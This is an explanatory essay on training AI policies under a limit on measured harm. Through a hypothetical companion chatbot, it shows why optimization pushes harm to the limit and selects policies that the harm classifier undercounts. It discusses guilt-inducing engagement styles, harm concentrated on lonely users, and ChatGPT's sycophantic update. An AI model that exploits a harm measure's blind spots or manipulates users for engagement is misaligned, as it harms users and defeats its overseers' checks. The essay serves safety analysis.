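# How optimization pushes AI policies to the edge of a harm limit

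## Maximizing engagement or helpfulness under a limit on harm

In AI training, constrained optimization means maximizing a reward score, such as engagement or helpfulness, while keeping a harm score at or below a fixed level. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed it as the standard way to write safety requirements into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Its test cases were simulated robots. The same idea is now applied to chatbots. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for GPT-5 that aims for the most helpful answer a safety policy permits.

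Training under a harm limit may produce a system that does as much harm as the limit allows, and the harm score may leave out much of the damage that system does.

### A companion chatbot and its limit

A companion chatbot is an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. A company that runs one earns money when people come back, so it has a reason to train the chatbot for return visits. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe such a chatbot at Chai Research. They trained a reward model, a second neural network that predicts from past user behaviour whether a reply will hold the user's interest. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies and showed the user the one with the highest predicted engagement. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew up to 70% longer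 and retention, the share of users who return, rose by more than 30%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that daily and weekly return rates had also become an important yardstick for ChatGPT by April 2025.

Now suppose the company adds a limit. It runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over every finished conversation and marks the harmful ones. It allows at most one marked conversation in a thousand.

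The policy here is the trained model that determines what the chatbot replies at each turn. The reward is 1 if the user returns the next day and 0 otherwise. The harm measure is the classifier's mark, and the harm limit, written d, is one in a thousand. True harm is what users suffer, whether or not the classifier registers it. The company's problem is then:

maximize E[reward] subject to E[measured harm] ≤ d

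E stands for the expected value, the average over users, conversations and chance, and the maximization runs over all available policies. When each decision affects what comes next, researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use almost the same formulation for language models in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. In their version, a learned reward model scores helpfulness, a learned cost model scores harm, and an extra penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the original model.

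The formula uses the classifier's score in place of true harm, so the limit is only as good as the classifier. Harm is hard to classify partly because it is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused, but a harm classifier has to detect events about as rare. At such rates, small differences in method change the result considerably, and a classifier that catches a useful share of the real cases will also raise many false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless conversations, it will flag roughly a hundred harmless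 conversations for every harmful one. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

Counting harmful conversations one by one also misses some harm. OpenAI notes elsewhere that warning signs can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary talk. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) compared companion-chatbot users at two points in time and found that heavy early use predicted heavy later use, which in turn was associated with lower well-being. The associations were small (−0.02 to −0.03) and do not establish cause. If the effect is real, though, it could build up over hundreds of conversations, none containing anything a classifier should flag.

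The E in front of measured harm means that the limit applies to an average, regardless of who bears the harm. A hundred marked conversations in 100,000 may involve a hundred different people or the same five. Ray and colleagues list stricter versions, including a cap on the probability that total measured harm passes some level, a cap on the average over the worst outcomes, and a separate cap for every situation the system can encounter. Limiting the plain average remains the usual choice.

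### Why a limit and not a price or a ban

The obvious alternative to a limit is for the company to maximize a weighted sum, E[reward] − w × E[measured harm], in which each marked conversation lowers the total by w. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release note for a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. Under a limit, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

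For the chatbot, w would have to express how many return visits make up for one harmful conversation. Few companies would want to write that number down. They also couldn't use it to predict how much harm to expect, since, as Ray and colleagues point out, no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right weight before training. The system learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing useful if it is too large.

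In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a simple classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The fourteen smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached 70% at 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked. In some problems, however, no fixed weight works. In their toy example, every weight below 1 leads to a solution that ignores the limit, while every weight above 1 drives the restricted quantity to zero.

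Their other objection concerns accountability. Raising a limit is a visible decision to accept more harm, but lowering the weight on harm has the same effect and looks like routine tuning. Something close to this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals whose relative weights shape the result. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check. The company did not intend to permit more sycophancy, but it changed the mix of signals without a stated limit to keep sycophancy at its previous level.

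So a limit spares designers from deciding how much reward offsets a given amount of harm, and it prevents any gain in reward, however large, from justifying measured harm above d. The drawback is that harm within the limit doesn't affect the score, whereas every marked conversation lowers a weighted sum. A chatbot with 50 marks per 100,000 conversations therefore scores no better for it than one with 100. Ramirez and colleagues themselves would keep penalties for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. A classifier's count of harmful conversations is a proxy, and it is not obvious why one in a thousand should be acceptable but one in nine hundred should not.

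In a common method, the designer chooses the harm limit and training adjusts the weight on measured harm, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when harm is below the limit. This weight is called the multiplier, and Chittepu and colleagues describe it as a "shadow price for harmfulness".

Unlike both of these, a ban would forbid any single reply whose harm score passes some threshold, with no weekly allowance. Such a rule is hard to train for. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that it must hold for every possible response, and that methods such as Safe RLHF, which trains a language model against separate reward and cost models, therefore relax it to a limit on expected cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a limit on expected cost, arguing that enforcing the rule on each sample makes optimization brittle. A description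 of such training may therefore seem to prohibit harmful replies when the training only limits average harm. Even a true ban on single replies would allow a conversation that is harmful only as a whole.

### Two claims that can come apart

We can separate the worries about the chatbot into two claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other. The boundary claim is that the policy ends up at the measured limit on harm or just inside it. The measurement claim is that the trained policy does more harm than is measured, because training used that measure to select the policy.

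Suppose the chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a week, so the limit allows the classifier to mark 100 as harmful. Before training for return visits, the classifier marks 40, and a panel of clinicians who read every conversation also finds 40 harmful ones. If training raises both counts to 100, the boundary claim is true and the measurement claim is false. The company gets the amount of harm it agreed to, which may be too much, but its reports are accurate. If instead the classifier still marks 40 and the panel finds 150, the measurement claim is true and the boundary claim is false. Training has produced a manner, perhaps a gentle discouragement from seeing friends, that brings people back and that the classifier was not built to detect, so the company's reports still show harm well below the limit.

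The measurement claim is causal, so showing that a classifier undercounts harm is not enough to support it. A classifier that always misses half of all harm leaves a gap between true and measured harm under any policy, trained or not, and the company could correct for it by halving the limit. That correction fails if the gap grows with training. A test of the claim must therefore compare the same system before and after training, or compare systems trained with and without the measure.

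Optimization does not always push a policy to the edge of a harm limit. The limit may not be binding. For example, if the chatbot that wins the most return visits draws only 60 marks, the limit changes nothing. Training may also stop before the policy reaches the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best permitted policy is exactly at the limit when the limit is binding, but they observe that standard methods often settle inside it.

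The measurement claim rests on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. It holds that a measure which tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people or training algorithms use it as a target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that not every proxy turns harmful under optimization, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) says the outcome depends on how often the proxy's error takes extreme values. If extreme errors are rare compared with extreme values of the real goal, a high score still mostly reflects the goal and optimization stays useful. If extreme errors are common, further optimization first stops helping and then does damage. Both works discuss scores that training maximizes, whereas a harm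 measure under a limit only has to stay low enough, so a separate argument is needed to show whether the law applies there.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues responded to critics who argued that a badly designed cost function produces an unsafe system just as a badly designed reward does, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost function. They answered that developers can learn cost functions from human data, as they do rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward does. This may make good harm measures easier to build, but it leaves open what happens when training pushes against a measure that is still imperfect.

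The sycophantic ChatGPT update shows how hard it is to assign a real case to either claim. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then tested those on users. Users were more likely to return daily to one version, which OpenAI released and began withdrawing within days. The candidates were chosen partly for high safety scores, not for being close to a limit on harm, so the case doesn't support the boundary claim. It fits the measurement claim better, because OpenAI had no launch test for the behaviour that caused the trouble. But the company traced the flaw to the mix of training signals, and the choice among finished candidates may only have let it through.

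### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical arguments can show where the best policy lies and when errors in the harm measure must matter, for every system that meets their assumptions. But they can't show whether a particular training run gets close to that policy or how large a real classifier's errors are.

The training runs come from simulated control tasks. In Safety Gym, a robot crosses a cluttered space and the simulator records a cost for every unsafe contact, so researchers can measure exactly how close to the limit a policy ends up. The recorded cost is the only harm in the simulation, so measured and true harm are identical, and an experiment on the measurement claim has to add a measurement error deliberately.

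With language models, the harm measure is a learned model that makes its own errors, so the experiment is closer to the chatbot case. True harm is hard to measure in these experiments because researchers usually estimate it with another model. Chittepu and colleagues graded the same kinds of replies with two sets of judges. Harm scores from dedicated reward and cost models changed substantially as the weight on harm rose, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed for the method that picks the best of several complete replies. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the dedicated models. GPT-4o-mini apparently combined both qualities into a single judgment of how good a reply was. A finding that true harm exceeds measured harm can therefore depend on which model graded the replies.

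Observation of deployed products is the only source of evidence that involves people who can be harmed. But outsiders seldom know whether a company set a limit on harm or what it was, and they rarely see the same product trained without one. The measurements also change, and OpenAI cautions that its future figures on distressed users may not be directly comparable with its past ones.

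## Why the best policy uses up the harm it is allowed

Suppose the companion chatbot can reply in three styles. Style A is polite and brief, style B is warm, and style C is clingy and makes users feel guilty for leaving. Suppose also that the company now allows the chatbot to have up to 2 conversations in 1,000 that the classifier marks as harmful.

| Reply style | Engagement score | Marked conversations per 1,000 |
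|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

Style C brings the most engagement but breaks the limit. Style B is the best single style within the limit, but it uses only half the allowed harm, so the company can increase engagement by using style C some of the time. If the chatbot uses C in a share p of conversations and B in the rest, engagement is 8 + 2p and harm is 1 + 4p. Harm reaches the limit of 2 marked conversations per 1,000 at p = 0.25. The best mix is therefore 75% B and 25% C, with engagement of 8.5.

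### The boundary theorem

Fan and colleagues prove the same result for constrained Markov decision processes with a finite number of actions and states (the situations a policy can face). If at least one policy meets the harm limit d, and every policy with the highest unconstrained reward exceeds it, then every best permitted policy has measured harm of exactly d.

The proof mixes two policies in a way that averages both their rewards and their harms. Fan and colleagues do this by averaging the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected harm are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and any average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. A chatbot can get the same averages by tossing a weighted coin before each conversation and following one of the two policies for the whole conversation.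 Averaging the action probabilities at each step would not give these averages, because an early reply changes what happens later in the conversation.

Write R for a policy's expected reward and H for its expected measured harm. The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose a best permitted policy P has slack, so H(P) < d.
2. Let Q be a policy with the highest unconstrained reward. By assumption, H(Q) > d. Q must also earn more than P. If they earned the same, P would have the highest unconstrained reward and still meet the limit, and the theorem assumes that no such policy exists.
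3. Follow Q with probability t and P otherwise. The mix earns (1 − t)R(P) + tR(Q), which is more than R(P) whenever t is above zero.
4. The harm of the mix is (1 − t)H(P) + tH(Q). It stays within the limit as long as t is no larger than (d − H(P)) / (H(Q) − H(P)), and this fraction is positive because P has slack.
5. A small enough t therefore gives a permitted policy that earns more than P, so P was not a best permitted policy after all.

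If P is style B and Q is style C, the fraction in step 4 is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), the 25% found above. The proof holds even if the system does not seek harm or know that a limit exists. H is measured harm throughout, so the theorem does not establish how much true harm people suffer when the policy is at the limit.

Fan and colleagues think a good policy should sit at the boundary, and write that the objective is "not merely to remain feasible". Their training method therefore adds a push toward the limit from both sides, and they rate methods partly by how little slack remains. In their simulated navigation task, their method left the least. Minimizing slack makes sense when the cost is something like fuel, because any unused budget is wasted, but when the cost is harm to people, slack means fewer people harmed. The push also depends only on the distance to the limit, so it raises cost even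 where the extra cost earns no reward.

The need to mix also arises beyond the three styles. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the set of all occupancy measures as a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Without a limit, at least one corner is a best policy. A limit cuts off part of the solid, and the best remaining point can lie partway along an edge between two corners. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) gives conditions under which a problem with N limits has a best policy that mixes N + 1 simpler ones, so a problem with one limit has a best policy that mixes two. In a two-state example from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the only best policy randomizes, except under special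 starting conditions.

### What the multiplier measures

If the company loosens the limit from 2 to 3, the chatbot can use style C in half of its conversations, and engagement rises from 8.5 to 9. The multiplier, which is the engagement gained per extra marked conversation in 1,000, is therefore 0.5 at this limit. It changes with the limit. Below 1, the best policy mixes A and B, and each extra unit of harm adds 3 units of engagement. Between 1 and 5 each extra unit adds 0.5, and above 5 it adds nothing. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1 would therefore reduce engagement by about 6%, from 8.5 to 8, while lowering it from 1 to 0 would reduce engagement from 8 to 5.

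The multiplier is also the weight on harm at which the best policy under the limit maximizes engagement minus weighted harm. At a weight of 0.5, style A scores 5, and B and C both score 7.5, so no mix can score above 7.5. A policy with harm of 2 or less therefore can't have engagement above 7.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.5. The 75/25 mix reaches 8.5, so it is the best policy within the limit.

At a weight of 0.5, however, every mix of B and C scores the same, so the weight does not single out that mix. At 0.4 the best policy always chooses C, with harm of 5, and at 0.6 it always chooses B, with harm of 1. The toy problem of Ramirez and colleagues, in which no fixed weight gave the desired result, has the same kind of jump. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that weights and limits express the same trade-offs as long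 as some policy keeps harm strictly below the limit.

After each round, their training rule raises the multiplier in proportion to any excess harm or lowers it in proportion to any slack, but never below zero. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the chatbot adopts the best style for the current multiplier in each round. At 0.4 it uses C, which exceeds the limit by 3, so the multiplier rises to 0.7. Style B is then best and leaves slack of 1, so the multiplier falls to 0.6, then to 0.5 (where the styles tie and we assume the chatbot keeps B), and then back to 0.4. The cycle repeats, with three rounds of B for each round of C. The average over many rounds is the best mix, but in any single round the chatbot uses only B or only C.

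For a best policy, the multiplier times the slack is always zero, a property called complementary slackness. At a limit of 2, the multiplier is 0.5 and there is no slack. At a limit of 6, the best policy is C, which leaves slack of 1, and the multiplier is zero because loosening the limit would not increase engagement. A company that has found its best permitted policy can therefore tell from the multiplier whether the limit reduces its engagement.

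### Who bears the harm

The company can carry out the 75/25 mix by picking a style at random for each conversation or by permanently assigning each user one style. Suppose it has 400 users who each hold 1,000 conversations. If it picks a style for each conversation, every user can expect 2 harmful ones. If it assigns styles by user, the 100 users who get style C can expect 5 each, and the other 300 can expect 1 each. The expected total is 800 harmful conversations either way, but under assignment by user, a quarter of the users have 500 of them. Engagement is 8.5 in both cases, so a limit on average harm gives the company no reason to prefer the more even arrangement.

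If style C engages some users more than others, the company gains by concentrating the harm on those users. Suppose that switching from style B to style C raises engagement by 4 for a quarter of users, perhaps the loneliest, and by only 1.33 for everyone else. The average gain is still 2. A policy that can tell the users apart does best by giving style C to exactly that quarter. Harm is still 2 per 1,000, but engagement rises to 9, compared with 8.5 when a random quarter of users gets style C.

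An average limit loosely restricts how concentrated the harm can be. With an average of 2, at most 40% of users can face a rate of 5 or more, and at most 2% can face a rate of 100 or more.

The problem is worse when safe replies earn credit. Many cost models give negative scores to replies they consider safe, and training then requires an average score of zero or less. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the result "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers one prompt with a score of −10 and another with a score of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although its second answer is unsafe. They also started with a model whose average score was already below the limit although nearly half its replies were unsafe, and further training under the average limit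 did not make it safer. Counting marked conversations avoids this because a harmless conversation counts as zero and so cannot offset a harmful one.

Their remedy is to penalize each reply's harm score above zero and give no credit for scores below zero. On Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, the cost model rated 96% of replies safe after this training, compared with 91% after Safe RLHF. On another set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72% and 51% of replies safe, respectively. Helpfulness scores also rose slightly, whereas Safe RLHF lowered them. However, a total made up only of positive scores can never fall below zero, so no policy can meet a limit of zero with room to spare, and the usual link between multipliers and limits may fail. Peng and colleagues therefore use a penalty weight that never decreases during training, up to a cap.

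### Limits for each user and for the worst cases

The company could limit expected harm to 2 per 1,000 for each user separately. In the example with different kinds of users, nobody could then have style C permanently, and the best policy would use it in 25% of each person's conversations. Engagement would fall from 9 to 8.5, but total harm would stay the same because the boundary theorem now applies to each user. The harm rate would double from 1 to 2 per 1,000 for three quarters of users. A per-user limit protects the people who would have borne the most harm, but the company has to lower the limit to reduce total harm.

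A per-user limit is also hard to check. At the permitted rate, someone who holds 50 conversations would have an average of 0.1 marked conversations, so the company could learn almost nothing from that person's count. It would have to rely on the harm predicted for each type of user.

A strict enough limit on each user's average rate of harmful conversations can also limit the chance that the user ever has one. Paternain and colleagues want a robot to have at most a small probability δ of leaving a safe region at any point during a run. They show that this holds if the robot's chance of being outside the region, averaged over the steps, is at most δ divided by the number of steps. By the same reasoning, if a user who holds 100 conversations should have at most a 5% chance of any harmful one, the company can limit that user's average to 0.5 per 1,000. In the original example, that lowers engagement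 from 8.5 to 6.5.

Another option is to limit the average harm in the worst cases. The value at risk at the 95% level is the harm that 95% of cases do not exceed, and the conditional value at risk is roughly the average harm in the other 5%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for rewards, in which training maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of a model's replies. When the company assigns the original styles by user, the average rate is 5 for the worst-off quarter of users and 3 for the worst-off half. A limit of 2 on either group's average would rule out that arrangement.

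The result depends on what counts as a case. If the cases are conversations and the classifier only marks each one as harmful or not, then the worst 1% includes every conversation marked harmful, as long as fewer than 1% are marked. The average over that 1% is 100 times the overall average, so the new limit is equivalent to the old one. A limit on the worst conversations adds a further constraint only if the harm measure also reflects how bad they are.

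Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, tested the idea with a graded cost model, comparing a trained model's harm scores with the starting model's percentile by percentile. In one version only the worst percentiles counted, as in conditional value at risk. The cost model rated 97% of that version's replies safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. However, its average harm score was somewhat higher than Safe RLHF's, and its replies won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged its reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Limiting the tail seems to have reduced the worst scores from the cost model used in training, but the evidence from an independent judge is much weaker.

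Limiting the probability of harm but not its size can make the worst outcomes worse. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out the best plan for an investor who may have at most, say, a 1% probability of ending up below a wealth floor. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys enough protection to stay exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which together have a probability of exactly 1%, the investor buys none, because protection costs most there and a ruinous loss counts the same as a small one under the limit. The money spent on protection for other markets leaves this investor poorer in the worst markets than an investor with no limit.

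That last effect is modest. For the settings Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst markets were 1% to 10% larger than an unconstrained investor's. But they also found that losses in those markets were often two to ten times as large under a limit on the probability of a loss as under a limit on its expected size.

The chatbot's limit is a probability limit too, because the average of a yes-or-no mark is the chance of a mark. Suppose a variant of style C gets the same 5 marks per 1,000 conversations, but its marked conversations do twice as much damage and its engagement is 10.2. The best policy then replaces C with the variant, which raises engagement from 8.5 to 8.55. Neither the chatbot's limit nor the investor's accounts for severity, although the investor's percentages do not apply to the chatbot, which has no insurance to pay for. The company could correct this by weighting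 each mark by the damage done, if it can measure that damage.

### When the best policy stays inside the limit

The theorem applies only when the limit binds, and it does not bind if at least one of the policies with the highest reward meets it. If designers found a style with engagement of 10 and harm of 1.5, the company could use it alone and leave slack of 0.5 without losing any engagement. Whether a limit binds therefore depends on how far reward and harm conflict among high-reward policies. A limit can also start to bind as the system improves. A chatbot that has learned only styles A and B does best with B and leaves slack of 1, but the limit of 2 binds once the chatbot learns style C, so slack early in training is weak evidence of slack later.

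Restricting the choice of policies can also leave some of the allowed harm unused. If the company has to choose one style for everyone, its best choice is B, with harm of 1. Fan and colleagues extend their theorem to a restricted set of policies only when that set contains one as good as the best permitted policy overall. Language models already choose their words at random, so they can in principle mix styles, but a company choosing which of several finished models to release may have to pick one for everyone. For large neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the reward lost by restricting the policy shrinks in proportion to the network's approximation error.

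A policy can fall only slightly short of the best reward and still leave a lot of slack. By the weighted-sum argument, slack is at most the reward shortfall divided by the multiplier. Style B falls 0.5 short of the best engagement and the multiplier is 0.5, so its slack can be at most 1, which is what it has. At a limit of 0.5, where the multiplier is 3, the same shortfall would allow slack of at most 0.17. Nearly optimal policies therefore have to stay close to the limit only when more harm would increase reward a lot.

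The theorem as Fan and colleagues state it does not cover the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version, the reference model. That penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' reply probabilities differ, and is not a weighted sum of action frequencies. The proof still works with reward minus penalty in place of reward, because mixing two policies never produces a larger penalty than the average of their penalties. The mix in step 3 therefore does at least as well as before.

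The penalty can keep harm below the limit. Suppose the reference model uses A in 60% of conversations, B in 30% and C in 10%, which gives harm of 0.8. With a penalty weight of 5, the best policy raises the share of C to 19% and harm to about 1.3, so the limit of 2 has no effect. With a penalty weight of 2, harm would reach about 2.35 without a limit, so the best permitted policy again has harm of exactly 2. The penalty also makes the best mix of styles change gradually with the weight on harm instead of jumping, so a fixed harm weight of about 0.16 gives harm of 2.

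Finally, training may stop before it finds the best policy. Fan and colleagues show that a policy with a small amount of slack can gain reward from a small step toward the limit if, at that point, the changes that raise reward also tend to raise harm. Otherwise, using the slack may bring no immediate gain in reward. Karwowski and colleagues propose deliberately stopping early when the reward is an imperfect proxy, and prove that their stopping rule prevents further training from reducing the true reward. Under a harm limit, stopping early leaves slack if training began with a cautious model and raised harm gradually. But it can leave harm above the limit if the multiplier started at zero and has not yet risen enough. In the three-style example with a step size of 0.1, the chatbot uses only style C for the first two rounds, so a company that stopped there would release a policy with two and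 a half times the permitted harm.

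## Why errors in the harm measure matter most at the limit

A policy that uses its full allowance of 2 marked conversations per 1,000 may cause more true harm than that, or less. The two would be equally likely if the classifier overcounted as often as it undercounted and nobody had used its counts to choose the policy. But training uses those counts, so it tends to keep policies whose harm the classifier undercounts.

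### The selection argument

The argument has four premises.

1. The limit binds, so some policies with true harm above the limit earn more engagement than every policy with true harm within it. Call these policies tempting.
2. The classifier's error differs from one policy to another.
3. Training compares many policies and keeps the most engaging one whose measured harm is within the limit.
4. The classifier underestimates at least one tempting policy by enough for it to pass.

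Training therefore ends with a policy whose true harm exceeds the limit. The tempting policy that passed earns more engagement than every policy truly within the limit, so only another tempting policy can beat it. Errors in the other direction don't offset this, because when the classifier overestimates the harm of an acceptable policy, training just rejects that policy. The company may lose some engagement, but the winning policy is no less harmful.

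Suppose the limit is 2, the classifier's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tempting policies have a true harm of 3. (An even mix of styles B and C is one such policy, with engagement of 9.) A tempting policy passes only if the classifier underestimates its harm by at least 1, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. If training tries 10 such policies with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 21%. If it tries 100, the chance rises to 90%, even though the classifier is just as accurate.

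Real training adjusts one policy in small steps rather than choosing from a list, so the number of candidates stands for how many distinct behaviours it tries. More capable training tries more of them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result for maximized objectives in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe even when the objective is wrong, and the danger comes from an optimizer good enough to find extreme outcomes.

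Leaving slack below the limit protects against the same errors. If the company used a policy with a true harm of 1, the classifier could be off by 0.5 in either direction and the true harm would still be half the company's limit.

### The size and price of a safety margin

The company could enforce a limit of 1.5 in training to keep true harm below 2. A tempting policy would then pass only if the classifier underestimated its harm by at least three standard deviations, and the chance that at least one of 100 such policies passes would fall from 90% to 13%. At a multiplier of 0.5, this margin would lower engagement from 8.5 to 8.25.

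The protection weakens as training searches more widely. With 1,000 tempting candidates, at least one passes 74% of the time despite the margin. To get back to 13%, the company would need a margin of about 0.82, which would reduce engagement by 0.41. With a million candidates, it would need a margin of about 1.57, which would reduce engagement by about 2.2, a quarter of the original. The margin grows slowly, but engagement falls faster once the margin pushes harm below 1, because each unit of harm below that point is worth 3 in engagement.

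Engineers often set margins in standard deviations. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, calculate that a margin of 5.24 standard deviations keeps the risk of breaking a constraint below one in a million when errors are normal. They restrict the method to cases where there are strong reasons to believe that errors are random and extreme ones rare. Their calculation also assumes that the decision is fixed before anyone sees the errors. When training picks the best of many candidates, the risk can be multiplied by as much as the number of candidates.

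### Optimal solutions with no room for error

The best-known evidence that optimal solutions are fragile comes from linear programming, in which a solver maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard collection. They then changed the coefficients that looked like measurements by random amounts of up to 0.01% and checked whether each solution still met its constraints. In 13 problems, the solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required value. In 6 of those, the violation was over 100%.

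*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) describes a constraint in the problem PILOT4 that requires a sum to be at least 23.4. The optimal solution makes the sum exactly 23.4 by adding one term of about 104,958 to negative terms that total about −104,935. Errors of 0.1% in the negative terms can therefore add up to about 105, which is about 4.5 times the required value. Random errors broke the constraint half the time, as expected when a solution has no slack and errors are equally likely in both directions.

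These errors came after the solver had finished, so the study supports only part of the selection argument. It shows that a solution at the limit has no margin for error, but not that optimization selects for errors. The size of the violations also doesn't indicate how large they would be for the chatbot. PILOT4 magnifies errors because huge terms nearly cancel, whereas a classifier that misses 1% of harmful conversations understates harm by 1%.

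In the NETLIB problems, solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1% were less than 1% worse in every case. The loss can be larger in other problems. In Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 survey, the antenna design that was best without errors had a stray-signal level of 0.018, but errors of 0.1% in its settings raised that level to between 97 and 536. A robust design stayed near 0.065 with or without the errors, which is far better in practice but more than three times the first design's error-free level.

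### Evidence that optimizers find the errors

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the selection effect in three engineering problems: a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. In each, an optimizer looked for the cheapest design that satisfied a learned model of a constraint, and a simulator then checked that design against the true constraint. Without a margin, the chosen designs broke the true constraint in 48.8%, 36.6% and 50.7% of cases. Adding a margin large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random designs lowered these rates only slightly, to 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%.

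In a further experiment on the reactor and the plant, such a margin covered as few as 17% of the designs that the optimizer chose. Thind and colleagues compared these designs with random ones equally close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered fewer of the chosen designs, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so closeness to the boundary could not explain the low coverage. When they added a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a safe design, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs. The optimizer was therefore choosing designs whose risk the model underestimated, mainly when the objective pushed it to the boundary.

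A larger margin, set at a 99% level, covered the chosen designs for one type of learned model but made their objective values 20% to 26% worse. For a neural network, the margin still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

Their remedy is to test a margin on the designs that the optimizer chooses with it. To keep the violation rate at or below 12%, they solve 300 new problems, check each answer in the simulator and accept the margin if at most 19 answers break the constraint. On further problems, the 22 accepted margins that they rechecked had violation rates of 5% or less, and the 8 rejected ones had rates of 13% to 20%. Choosing and testing one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. A chatbot company has no simulator of true harm, so it would need clinicians to read thousands of conversations from the trained policy, because only a few in 1,000 are harmful.

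### How a limit compares with a maximized score

Errors also mislead an optimizer that maximizes a score. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the "optimizer's curse": the estimate for the best-looking option is usually too favourable, because that option looks best partly by luck. A binding limit on average harm has the same effect. The best permitted policy maximizes engagement minus the multiplier times measured harm. Since measured harm is true harm minus any underestimate, that is the same as maximizing:

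engagement − multiplier × true harm + multiplier × underestimate

At a multiplier of 0.5, underestimating a style's harm by one unit has the same effect on training as adding 0.5 to its engagement. Suppose training discovers style D, which matches style C in engagement (10) and true harm (5), but the classifier marks only 3 of its conversations per 1,000. An even mix of B and D then has engagement of 9 and measured harm of 2, so it replaces the old best policy, though its true harm is 3. If the classifier marks only 2 of D's conversations per 1,000, D alone also has measured harm of 2, and the company can use it for everything, with engagement of 10 and true harm of 5.

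A larger underestimate of harm would not increase engagement further here, because D already has the highest engagement and the limit would no longer bind. Under a weighted sum with a fixed penalty on harm, however, a larger underestimate would keep raising the score, because every mark avoided adds to it.

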